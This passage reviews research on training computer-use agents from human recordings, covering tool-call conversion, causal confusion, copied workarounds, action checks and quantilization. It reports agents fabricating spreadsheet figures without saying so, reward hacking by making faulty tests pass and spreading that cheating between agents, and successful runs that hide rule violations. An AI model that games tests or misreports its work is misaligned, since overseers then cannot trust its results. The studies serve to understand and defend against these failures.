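Training on the human actions alone added 2.3 percentage points, or about three tasks. The situations people reached while working seem to have helped more. Claude chose most or all of the actions in both PC Agent-E's data and the 3,120 runs, but the agent did almost ten points better when the situations came from people. He, Jin and Liu attribute this to errors compounding in Claude's own runs. In a human recording, each example starts from a point on the person's path, so a poor suggestion from Claude doesn't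 affect the next example.

PC Agent-E's training reverses the roles in DAgger, where the learner supplies the situations and an expert supplies the actions. It also lacks DAgger's main benefit, because the agent still sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. When the step limit rose from 30 to 50, PC Agent-E's success rate fell to 31.4%. The agent often didn't notice that it had finished a task, so it kept going and undid its own work. He, Jin and Liu attribute this to the short recordings, which gave the agent little practice with long tasks or with recognising when to stop.

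The comparison probably understates the value of human choices, because training on the human actions alone used only a tenth as many examples. He, Jin and Liu also did not test Claude's suggestions without the human actions, so it is unclear what those actions contributed to the final score. The situations in the human recordings may have been more useful mainly because the recordings show completed tasks, whereas the 3,120 runs appear to include Claude's failures. A model's successful runs might provide equally good situations, as supporters of learning from attempts would expect.

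He, Jin and Liu also examined 50 tasks that the original model had failed and PC Agent-E completed. The improvement came mainly from better planning, such as checking results and correcting errors. They saw no significant improvement in the model's knowledge of the programs or the accuracy of its clicks. For this model, the 312 recordings were a useful starting point for Claude's advice but did little to teach unfamiliar software.

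### Where people click and agents write code

If an agent can do without most human choices, the route people take may not be the best one for a machine. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared how people and agents worked on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three freelancers for each task, which produced 48 human records. Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands agent with GPT-4o and with Claude Sonnet 4) also attempted every task, adding 64 records.

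A language model grouped the actions in each record into steps with a stated purpose, such as cleaning the data or making the slides. People and agents shared 83% of these steps, almost always in the same order. But people did the steps in programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, whereas agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos. In a more detailed comparison, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote code and 7.1% of the steps of people who did not.

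Agents took 88.3% less time than freelancers on tasks that both completed. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. These figures exclude the cost of having someone check the agents' work, which could be considerable because the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

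Some of the agents' failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read the amounts on scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and entered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another could not extract figures from the company reports it had received, so it searched the web for other copies. This may only waste time when the reports are public, but it could bring in the wrong data when a company's files are private. People also did useful things the instructions had not asked for. Two of the three freelancers who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets, but none of the agents did.

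Wang, Shao and colleagues also gave agents written versions of the human workflows. Using one, an agent went through the bills one at a time, extracted the amounts and produced a correct spreadsheet. On a data analysis task, the workflow did not help because the agent could not find the files and probably already knew the remaining steps. When a person found the files, the agent finished the job correctly, and the pair took 68.7% less time than the person working alone. These single demonstrations show that a human workflow can help, but not how often.

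The freelancers could use any software they liked, and about a quarter of their workflows involved AI tools. Records of people at work may therefore already contain AI output, and its share could grow as more people use AI.

### Speed and the number of decisions

Newer comparisons do not show a general speed advantage for agents. According to *OSExpert* (2026), agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex tasks in professional software. They succeeded at most 10% of the time on unfamiliar interfaces and on actions that needed fine control. People completed 82.6% of the very long, repetitive tasks in *OS-Marathon* (2026), while the best agent, GPT-5.4, completed 11.5%. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap in success may now be smaller.

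The results on speed may differ because some agents can write code and others can't. An agent that clicks has to call a large model before almost every action. In the *Work2Skill* recordings of OSWorld tasks, people took an average of 80 seconds for about 35 actions, or 2.3 seconds each. On the Salesforce tasks, OpenAI's agent took about 11 seconds per step, and the GPT-5 browser agent took about 50.

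At 11 seconds per step, an agent that follows a human route of 35 actions needs more than six minutes, but only about half a minute if it can do the same job with a script in three steps. These figures come from different tasks and are only illustrative, but they suggest why a human route can be a poor guide for an agent. A person can make many small clicks quickly, while an agent saves time by making fewer decisions that each do more.

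### Turning recorded clicks into tool calls

Developers can keep a recording of a person using software and change the actions in it. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that can both use the screen and call tools, which are ready-made commands such as one that creates a pivot table in a spreadsheet.

Offering an agent such tools often lowered its success rate. On 333 tasks from OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 61.9% using only the screen and 48.4% when it could also use tools. Qwen3-VL-8B almost never called a tool, and its success rate barely changed. Some of the screen-only scores come from published runs, so differences in set-up may explain part of the drop. Still, agents evidently have to learn when a tool is the better choice, and recordings of people clicking contain no examples of that choice.

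Hu and colleagues produce the missing examples from existing recordings:

1. They start with 10,000 successful runs. Of these, 8,500 come from OpenCUA's collection, which people recorded, and 1,200 come from models.
2. A language model reads each run and invents tools that could have done parts of it. If someone opened Chrome's menu, then the settings and then the language page, the tool might be a single command that opens the language settings.
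3. The model rewrites the run as a series of tool calls. The tools do not exist as working programs, so the model predicts what each call would return.
4. Another check compares each call with the screenshot taken after the original clicks. If the predicted effect does not match the screen, the system discards the call.
5. The system turns some of the calls back into the original clicks and removes those tools from the list. The agent therefore sees runs that mix clicks and calls, and has to manage when a tool is missing.

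About 82.5% of the calls pass the check against the screenshot. Human reviewers examined 100 accepted calls and agreed with the match in 93. The screenshots from the human recording are therefore evidence of what an imaginary tool would have achieved.

The agent first imitates the converted runs. It then trains by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 points where a run switches between clicks and tools, and finally practises whole tasks with working tools. In this last stage, the reward is

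R = R_format + R_success + 0.4 · R_tool + 0.2 · R_length

R_format rewards correctly formatted output, and R_success rewards a completed task. The other two terms count only when the agent succeeds. R_tool is 1 if the agent used tools on a task where they help, or avoided them on a task where they do not. Hu and colleagues labeled the tasks by having a strong model attempt each one with and without tools, and people checked the results.

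R_length compares a successful run of s steps with m, the average for the group of attempts at the same task:

R_length = 2 − s/m, if s is below m

R_length = exp( −(s − m) / (30 − m) ), otherwise

If the average is 20 steps, a run of 10 steps scores 1.5 and a run of 25 steps scores about 0.61. After weighting, these scores add 0.30 and 0.12 to the reward. The agent can therefore earn more reward by finding a shorter route than the recorded one.

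For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained the same starting model to use only the screen, with a similar amount of data.

| Stage | Screen only | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 29.0% | 28.2% |
| After training on recordings | 34.9% | 38.1% |
| After practice on whole tasks | 42.1% | 46.9% |

The converted recordings raised the success rate by about ten points, compared with six for ordinary clicks, though the converted version also included the extra training on switching points. The finished agent averaged 14.9 steps per task, compared with 19.3 for the starting model. When Hu and colleagues removed its tools, its success rate was 42.9%.

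The final scores may overstate the method's benefit, because 141 of the 339 practice tasks came directly from OSWorld, the source of the test tasks, and another 124 were rewritten versions. The researchers kept a group of tasks involving several applications out of practice, which makes it a fairer measure. On these tasks, the success rate rose from 9.8% to 18.5% after training on recordings and to 23.9% after practice on other tasks. On 107 Windows tasks, the agent scored 40.5% with tools and 37.7% without them.

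*ToolCUA* combines elements of all three views, because its agent learns from a large set of mostly human recordings, then improves through its own attempts. Like PC Agent-E, it keeps the situations that people reached and replaces many of their actions. But Hu and colleagues did not compare human recordings with successful runs by models, so their results do not show that the recordings had to come from people.

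### Where records help and where they slow an agent down

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that demonstrations supply unstated requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted tasks in Google Slides with and without a demonstration. Some instructions were vague, such as making a slide look more professional, and others stated exactly what to change. On 43 vague tasks, the success rate rose from 76.7% to 90.7% when the demonstration grouped the actions under named subgoals. On 42 precise tasks, demonstrations made no significant difference.

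Each demonstration listed clicks and keystrokes, but Claude did the tasks by sending commands directly to Google Slides. In one task, it had to add contact details to a slide that had no text area. Without help, it tried to write in a box that did not exist, but it learned from the demonstration that it had to create a text box first. An agent can therefore use the information in a human demonstration without following it click by click.

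Office instructions often leave out such details too. *Work2Skill* tested skills drawn from human demonstrations on stronger and more recent models. The tests covered 64 personal office and everyday tasks, versions of those tasks with changed details, and 286 general tasks from OSWorld. The table gives the share of tasks each model fully completed, without and with the skills.

| Model | Office and everyday tasks | Changed versions | OSWorld tasks |
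|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23% → 48% | 38% → 47% | 71% → 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42% → 50% | 45% → 55% | 78% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9% → 20% | 13% → 22% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% → 13% | 6% → 13% | 27% → 33% |

Even strong models gained from the skills, which suggests that capable agents can still benefit from human records. The gains were larger on personal tasks than on general ones. Opus 4.8 completed five more of the 64 office and everyday tasks but only four more of the 286 OSWorld tasks. This is probably because the recordings of personal tasks contained more information that the models lacked, though the two sets also differ in difficulty and grading method.

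GPT-5.5 gained the most on the exact tasks that people had demonstrated, completing 16 more of them. It completed six more of the changed versions. The smaller gain is a better guide to how much a worker's recording would help with the next similar job.

The results also depended heavily on how a model turned the recording into instructions. When an adapted version of the ShowUI-Aloha method produced instructions from the same demonstrations, Opus 4.8's success rate on the office and everyday tasks fell from 42% to 34%. In one restaurant booking task, GPT-5.5 scored 55 out of 100 with that method's instructions and 100 with the *Work2Skill* version. The *Work2Skill* instructions included rechecking fields that might reset when the model moved between pages, and looking at the alternative restaurants before confirming the booking.

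For unfamiliar software, the evidence is less direct. The large gains on Salesforce fit the idea that agents did not know its menus, but few of the models in that test are still current. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested written tutorials on 360 OSWorld tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 34.5% to 45.6%, but the stronger Qwen3.8-27B only from 65.7% to 68.2%. A model wrote most of the tutorials, so the result applies to guidance in general rather than to human records specifically. It suggests that guidance adds less as models learn common programs. This may not hold for a company's internal software, which models cannot learn from public data.

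Records seem most likely to slow an agent down when it already knows a shorter route or could write a script. The detour to the Reports page is direct evidence of this, but it is only one case. On OSWorld tasks, GPT-5.5 took 35% more steps with the *Work2Skill* instructions, while Opus 4.8 took 24% fewer. Part of GPT-5.5's increase may reflect more thorough work, since it also completed more tasks. The increase may also arise because the method requires written skills to use only visible on-screen actions, which could discourage a model from using a faster command.

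None of these studies varies unwritten conventions, familiarity with the software and the availability of code separately, so this division is partly an inference. The division implies that developers should keep the requirements a recording reveals and treat its clicks as optional. For an expense claim, the agent would need to know which receipts the finance department expects and who must approve the claim, but it could open the form through a different menu from the one used in the recording.

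## Which human shortcuts and mistakes an agent copies

An agent copying a recording has to distinguish the steps the task requires from incidental clicks, but the recording may not show why people did what they did. The agent may also link an action to the wrong part of the screen, or accurately copy a bad habit. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

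### A payment check that clerks skip

Suppose a company records its clerks making 100 payments to suppliers. Before each payment, a clerk can open a page that compares the supplier's bank details with those on file. The clerks skip this check for 80 payments. For 76 of those, they have already confirmed the details by phone, which the recording does not show. They check the other 20 on screen, so only 4 payments go out unverified.

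An agent trained on these recordings by behavioural cloning cannot identify which payments followed a phone call, so its best prediction for each payment is an 80% chance of skipping the check. The table shows what happens when such an agent takes over the next 100 payments and nobody phones the suppliers.

| Who makes the payments | Phone calls | On-screen checks | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
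| Clerks | 76 | 20 | 4 |
| Clone that skips as often as the clerks | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Clone that always takes the most common action | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Clone trained on recordings that include the calls | 0 | 83 | 17 |

The last clone does better because it can learn that the clerks always skipped the check after a call, but skipped it for only 4 of the 24 payments (17%) without one. If 1 in 200 payments had the wrong bank details, the clerks would send about 2 payments in 10,000 to the wrong account. The clone that skips the check at the same overall rate, whether or not there was a call, would send about 40.

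This problem does not show up in the cloning loss. A probability of 80% is the best possible prediction for these and any new recordings of the same clerks, so more data would only confirm it. The phone call is an unobserved confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the clerk's action and the result. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that cloning can match an expert's performance when there are no such factors. Foster and colleagues' favourable result for cloning depends on a similar condition.

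*LegacyWorld* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote instructions from screen recordings of expert work. The recordings had no separate log of keys or mouse events, so keyboard shortcuts, off-screen typing and the expert's unstated assumptions could be hard to see or missing.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Hidden reasons cause a further problem once the agent begins to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. Recordings of the expert do not show what the expert knew, so a model trained on them gives each box a probability of 50%. The model also learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

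This is a sound prediction about the expert. But when the model picks a box at random, it still predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the true chance is 50%. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, but only the expert's choice was evidence, because the expert knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result that follows. After acting, the model should update its estimate of θ with

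P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. A model that continues recorded sequences in effect uses

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The extra factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that the expert would have taken action a if θ were true. It belongs in the formula only when the expert chose the action.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But the extra factor (60% divided by 10%) multiplies those odds by six, so they double instead, and each failure makes the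 model more confident in the machine that failed.

In one run of 20 rounds, the model chose machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. A second run also settled on a wrong machine, and a third found the right one. With the correct formula, all three runs came to favour machine 1.

In the payment recordings, 76 of the 80 skipped checks followed a phone call, so a skipped check in the agent's own history looks like strong evidence that someone has phoned. The agent may then continue as the clerks did after a call, for example by ticking a box to confirm that the bank details are correct, which would create a record of a verification that never took place.

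The effect is small when the screen shows the hidden fact, such as in a note about the call on the payment page. Otherwise, recordings alone cannot correct it. To learn what should follow its own choices, the agent has to make some choices that differ from the clerk's, and once it does, the rest of the clerk's recording no longer applies. Another recording may show a clerk making the same choice as the agent, but that clerk may have known something different. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem.

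### The brake light

Even when the reason for an action is visible, the agent may respond to something else on the screen. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a clone that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives alone, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until it brakes. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives well.

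More information can therefore make a clone worse. The clone learns the false cue because most actions last for a while, so the last action usually predicts the next one. Suppose a recording has 20 frames per second, and the driver alternates between braking for two seconds and releasing the brake for two seconds. A clone that repeats the last action is right in 39 of every 40 frames. It is wrong only when the driver presses or releases the brake, which is when the decision matters.

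De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control problems and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without information about the demonstrator's previous action. In the games, this information appeared as a small number in the corner of the image. The networks that received it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the network that received the number predicted the demonstrator's actions in new recordings more accurately but played the game worse.

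The researchers generated these demonstrations synthetically, so the tests show the mechanism but not how often it occurs in human data. They also cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it. But when the clones controlled the car, the one given the path covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

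Desktop recordings contain similar cues. OpenCUA removed one by pairing each click with a screenshot from before the pointer moved. A false cue may also explain why the cloned web agent pressed Submit too early.

### Whether more data removes false cues

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, found that larger models and more human data reduced the problem. They collected more than 8,300 hours of people playing 3D video games and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. To test what the models relied on, they replaced some images with images from other scenes in the same game but left the recorded actions unchanged. If a model only repeats earlier actions, its predictions should hardly change. The predictions of larger models changed more, as did those of models trained on more data, except when the dataset was very small.

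This test measures whether a model uses the images, but not whether it responds to the right thing in them. In one maze, the player has to press three red buttons to unlock a door. Without an instruction, the models consistently failed to press all three, and the instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate substantially. Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button changes a player's recorded behaviour only slightly, so imitation gives little weight to pressing it. A bank check is also a small part of a long recording, so a clone could skip it even if every clerk had carried it out.

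*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) is less optimistic. It describes a controller that can imitate part of its training data perfectly by copying one of its own inputs, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. It also notes that almost every case of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Some researchers attribute the failures to unfamiliar situations rather than false cues.

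### Reactions that come too late

A recording can also pair an action with the wrong image because people take time to react. A player who sees an enemy presses the fire button a moment later, when the picture has already changed. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) measured the effect of this delay by pairing each recorded action with an earlier image and training clones with different time shifts.

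In three of five Atari games, the clones scored much higher when trained on actions paired with earlier images. The largest gain came from a shift of five frames, or about 83 milliseconds. Gains were smaller in a second dataset, where the game had waited for the player before each step, and the researchers reported improvements there at two frames, or 33 milliseconds. In the shooting game Doom, a shift of 114 milliseconds helped slightly. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend pairing actions with images from 100 milliseconds earlier.

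Office programs usually wait for the user, so a delay of a tenth of a second seldom matters. But people who know a program well may start typing before a slow window opens, or click where they expect a button to appear. A clerk may also act on an email they read ten minutes ago. A fixed time shift can't correct for this because the delay varies, and the agent needs the email in its history.

### When the screen outweighs the task

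Language models have general knowledge that the game-playing clones lacked, but they too can follow the wrong cue. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the user's task with the meaningless text "xxxx" partway through simulated household, science and shopping tasks. The agents could ask what the user wanted, but GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in 81% of its responses in the household tasks, 37% in science and 95% in shopping.

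The agents were generally more likely to continue when the next step was obvious. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time in such situations, for example after it had picked up an object and walked to a shelf. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted only 28.9% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then trained seven smaller models to imitate recorded runs that included the full task. As training went on, the models gave less weight to the words of the task and more to the current observation. The researchers also changed the task so that the recorded action was wrong, as if a shopper now wanted a red item instead of a blue one. In most settings, the models became more likely with training to take the recorded action anyway. A model trained by reinforcement learning changed in similar ways, so imitation is not the only cause.

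### Workarounds in real workplaces

An agent can also do the wrong thing by accurately copying people who cut corners. Shortcuts in the use of hospital software are well documented. In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues described 15 types of workaround in hospitals where nurses had to scan a patient's wristband before giving medicine. Some staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts or door frames and scanned those instead. The causes included unreadable wristbands, faulty scanners and emergencies. In a 2017 survey by Ayal Hassidim and colleagues, 220 of 299 medical staff said they had obtained a colleague's password for the patient records system.

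A recording of these workarounds would probably look normal, because the scan succeeds and the login is valid. Neither the screen nor the result shows that the nurse scanned a barcode on a door frame or that the doctor used someone else's account. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on recordings of real workarounds and tested whether it repeats them.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), which compares agents that learned to handle customer records from different teachers. One teacher avoided situations marked as high-risk, and the other ignored safety. The agents learned the training tasks about equally easily from either teacher, but had considerably more trouble carrying the safe teacher's behaviour over to new tasks. Careless habits may therefore spread to new work more readily than careful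 ones. However, the careless teacher ignored safety altogether, whereas a human workaround is often one bad step in otherwise careful work.

Turning recordings into written instructions may not remove such steps. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) warns that skills drawn from agents' past work can contain unnecessary steps and overly general rules. From the payment recordings, a model might write that the bank check is optional for regular suppliers, which would present an unexplained habit as company policy.

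### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

The evidence that agents copy bad practice from one another is much stronger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited code written just to pass particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

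Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' submitted code, which was usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. When this record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

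| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

However, agents do not always copy the cheats they see. In 84 cases from a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and each time it followed the rule and reported the faulty test.

The label seems to act as permission. When 68 agents working alone read that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated without having seen an example. But a cheat also shows other agents a method that works. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated.

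The influence partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference was much smaller (39% against 32%) when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

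These experiments concern programming and copying between agents, so they cannot show how often an agent would copy a person's workaround. One comparison also included cheats written by the experimenters. Agents copied those in 11 of 84 cases, and copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84. The two sets of cheats also differed in their code, so it is unclear whether authorship mattered.

The models' parameters also stayed fixed throughout, so the results apply most directly to demonstrations that an agent reads while it works. If a company presents a recording as an approved example, a shortcut in it would show the agent a method and suggest that the method is allowed.

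### Keeping only successful records

A simple remedy is to discard recordings that end in failure, as CC-Net's developers did. This works well when the measure of success captures what the developers want. Kanervisto and colleagues trained an agent to imitate 1,136 recorded human games of Atari's Q*bert, and it scored barely better than random play. An agent trained on only the 57 best games reached more than 20% of the human score.

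The same filter would do almost nothing for the payments, because nearly all of them arrive safely whether or not anyone verified the details. It can even make a shortcut more common. Let p(a) be the share of recordings that use method a, and s(a) its success rate. After the filter, the method's share is

p(a) · s(a) / Σ p(b) · s(b)

where the sum runs over all methods b. Suppose half the recordings use a shortcut that always finishes, and half use a careful method that finishes 80% of the time because the longer form sometimes times out. The filter raises the shortcut's share from 50% to 56%.

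Studies of agents suggest that checking only the final result can miss many procedural violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that 27% to 78% of the reported successes on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, concealed a violation in how the agent had done the work. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs that had perfect scores on a later version of the benchmark. Some of these violations were minor. A common one was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference to the outcome.

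More serious problems can also go unnoticed. *AgentS4D* (2026) identifies 4,461 unsafe runs by agents that work with files and other programs. In 818 of them, the delivered result contained no evidence of the unsafe behaviour. Of these, 810 completed the task, so a filter that checked only the result would have kept them as good examples. These figures describe agents' runs, and the share of human recordings with hidden violations may be quite different.

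### Recording the reasons

If the payment recordings included the phone calls, a clone could learn when the clerks considered the check unnecessary. If nobody made any calls, the clone would then leave 17 payments unverified instead of 80. If someone made the same calls as before and the clone could see them, it would leave about 4. It would still copy the clerks' 4 unexplained omissions, because a fuller record doesn't correct bad shortcuts.

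Asking people to explain their steps as they work, as ByteDance did for UI-TARS-2, can capture reasons that never appear on the screen. Reasons that a model writes afterwards are less reliable. For example, a model that sees only that a clerk skipped a check might write that the clerk had already verified the details. That would often be true, but the agent could learn to give the same explanation when nobody has verified anything.

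The agent must also learn to use the reasons included in demonstrations. Liu and colleagues trained a model on runs in which GPT-5.4 restated the task before choosing each action. The model still gave the task less weight as training continued. In one case, the model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

A change to the training objective worked better. For each recorded response, Liu and colleagues calculated the prediction loss under the real task and under a similar task with a different goal. They then took the ratio

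ρ = L(different task) / L(real task)

A high ρ means the model's prediction depends on the task. The new objective adds a penalty whenever ρ falls below its value at the start of training. Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Replacing the real task with a random one brought little benefit, perhaps because the recorded response was already unlikely under an unrelated goal. For the payments, pairs of cases that differ only in whether someone phoned would probably teach an agent more than many additional recordings.

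Developers can also record where people look. *GABRIL* (2025) presents a method that uses the demonstrator's gaze during training to steer a clone away from false cues. Gaze data could show that a driver was watching the pedestrian rather than the brake light, but it would not reveal a phone call.

### Asking an expert to correct the agent

An expert's corrections, as in DAgger, add less when the agent can already predict the expert well. But Ortega and colleagues argue that when the expert acts on information the agent can't see, the agent needs these corrections however much data it has. During training, the agent makes its own choice and then sees what the expert would have done at that point. This teaches it not to treat its own choices as evidence of what the expert knew.

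In the project by Yue and colleagues, people watched the game-playing agent and took control when it got stuck. These corrections made up less than 1% of the training recordings, and the researchers did not report how much the corrections contributed.

De Haan and colleagues looked for a way to ask the expert fewer questions. They trained one network that could work with any combination of its inputs switched off, so they could test which inputs it should ignore. They then asked the expert only about situations where different combinations led to different actions. On the two control problems, this method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for one and tens of thousands for the other to reach similar scores. The method did not help in the Atari games, possibly because agreement with the expert was a poor guide to the final score.

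Trying the combinations in the game and comparing scores helped there, but this requires a score that reflects the real goal. If the score counted only completed payments, the agent would have no reason to keep the bank check.

Corrections also depend on what the supervisor knows. A supervisor who sees only the agent's screen may assume that someone has phoned the supplier and approve the skipped check, but would correct it if they knew that nobody had called. If supervisors use the same workarounds as their staff, their corrections will preserve those workarounds.

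### Checking each step

A company can check an agent's actions before they take effect, so that it doesn't have to depend on what the agent has learned. The payment software could block any transfer that has neither an on-screen check nor a logged phone call. If it worked as intended, this rule would stop all 80 of the clone's unverified payments, and the 4 that the clerks would have let through. The company would not need to know why the clerks skipped the check.

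*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides some evidence for this approach. Written skills that helped agents with ordinary tasks, including expert-curated guidance, also led them to take more unsafe actions when a user made a harmful request. Checking actions before the agents carried them out reduced the number of unsafe actions without losing the skills' benefit on ordinary tasks.

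When several agents share their work, the timing of a check also matters. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when they saw an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

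Someone still has to write the rules, and a strict rule can block legitimate work. For example, some nurses scanned a barcode on a door frame because the patient's wristband was unreadable. An agent that is forbidden to use this workaround needs another approved way to identify the patient, or a person it can ask.

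## Whether staying close to human behaviour makes an agent safer

Rules that block particular actions protect only against dangers someone has foreseen. Keeping an agent close to human behaviour might also protect against unforeseen ones, because people at work rarely do anything catastrophic, such as wiping a shared drive or paying a company's whole balance to a stranger. An agent that acts as they do should rarely do such things either.

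In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses the purest version of this idea, an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The main attraction of such an agent is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would be a simple way to rule out most catastrophes.

However, developers usually want an agent to do more than copy people. To work faster or better than the people in the records, it has to depart from their behaviour. The safety case then depends on how much extra harm a given departure allows.

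### Sampling from the best human-like actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization in 2015. A quantilizer starts from the human prior p(a) and ranks the actions by the agent's own estimate of their value. It keeps the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of human behaviour, then picks one at random with probability proportional to p(a). It imitates people when q = 1. As q shrinks, its choice approaches the highest-valued action that people ever take.

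In the expense-claim example, people filled in the form 90% of the time, imported last month's report 9% of the time and used a script 1% of the time. The agent valued the form at 0.6, the import at 0.8 and the script at 1.0. With q = 10%, the best tenth of human behaviour consists of the script and the import, so the agent uses the script 10% of the time and the import 90%, for an average value of 0.82. If the script skips an approval check and is actually worth 0.2, the average is still 0.74. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the agent used the script 84% of the time, and the same overestimate reduced its average to 0.29.

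The quantilizer does well here because a fairly common action, importing the report, is clearly better than the usual one. *When to use quantilization* concludes that plain imitation is better when no such action exists.

The proof of the safety guarantee is short. The human probabilities of the selected actions add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each by q to make them add up to one. An action on the edge of the selected group may get less than this, and an action outside the group gets nothing. For every action, then,

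Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. Let c(a) be the harm that the action causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a)

The left side is the agent's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm if the agent only imitated people. The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of imitation. This limit holds even if the agent's value estimates are completely wrong and nobody knows which actions are harmful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy that satisfies such a limit.

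Suppose people take a certain harmful action once in 10,000 times. With q = 0.01, the agent takes it at most once in 100, and reaches that rate only if it mistakenly ranks the action among the best 1%.

Such mistakes are likely when a shortcut looks efficient. In the payment example, clerks left 4 of 100 payments unverified, and those were probably the quickest. An agent that ranks by speed with q = 0.04 could leave every payment unverified, the full 25-fold increase that the guarantee allows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a developer can keep adjusting the method to improve apparent performance while the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trustworthy starting distribution would come from.

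### When the guarantee fails

The limit restricts how much more often the agent takes an action than people do, but not how much less often. Suppose clerks occasionally stop to report a suspicious invoice, and the agent's value estimate counts only completed payments. Reporting then ranks near the bottom, so a quantilizer with a small q never does it.

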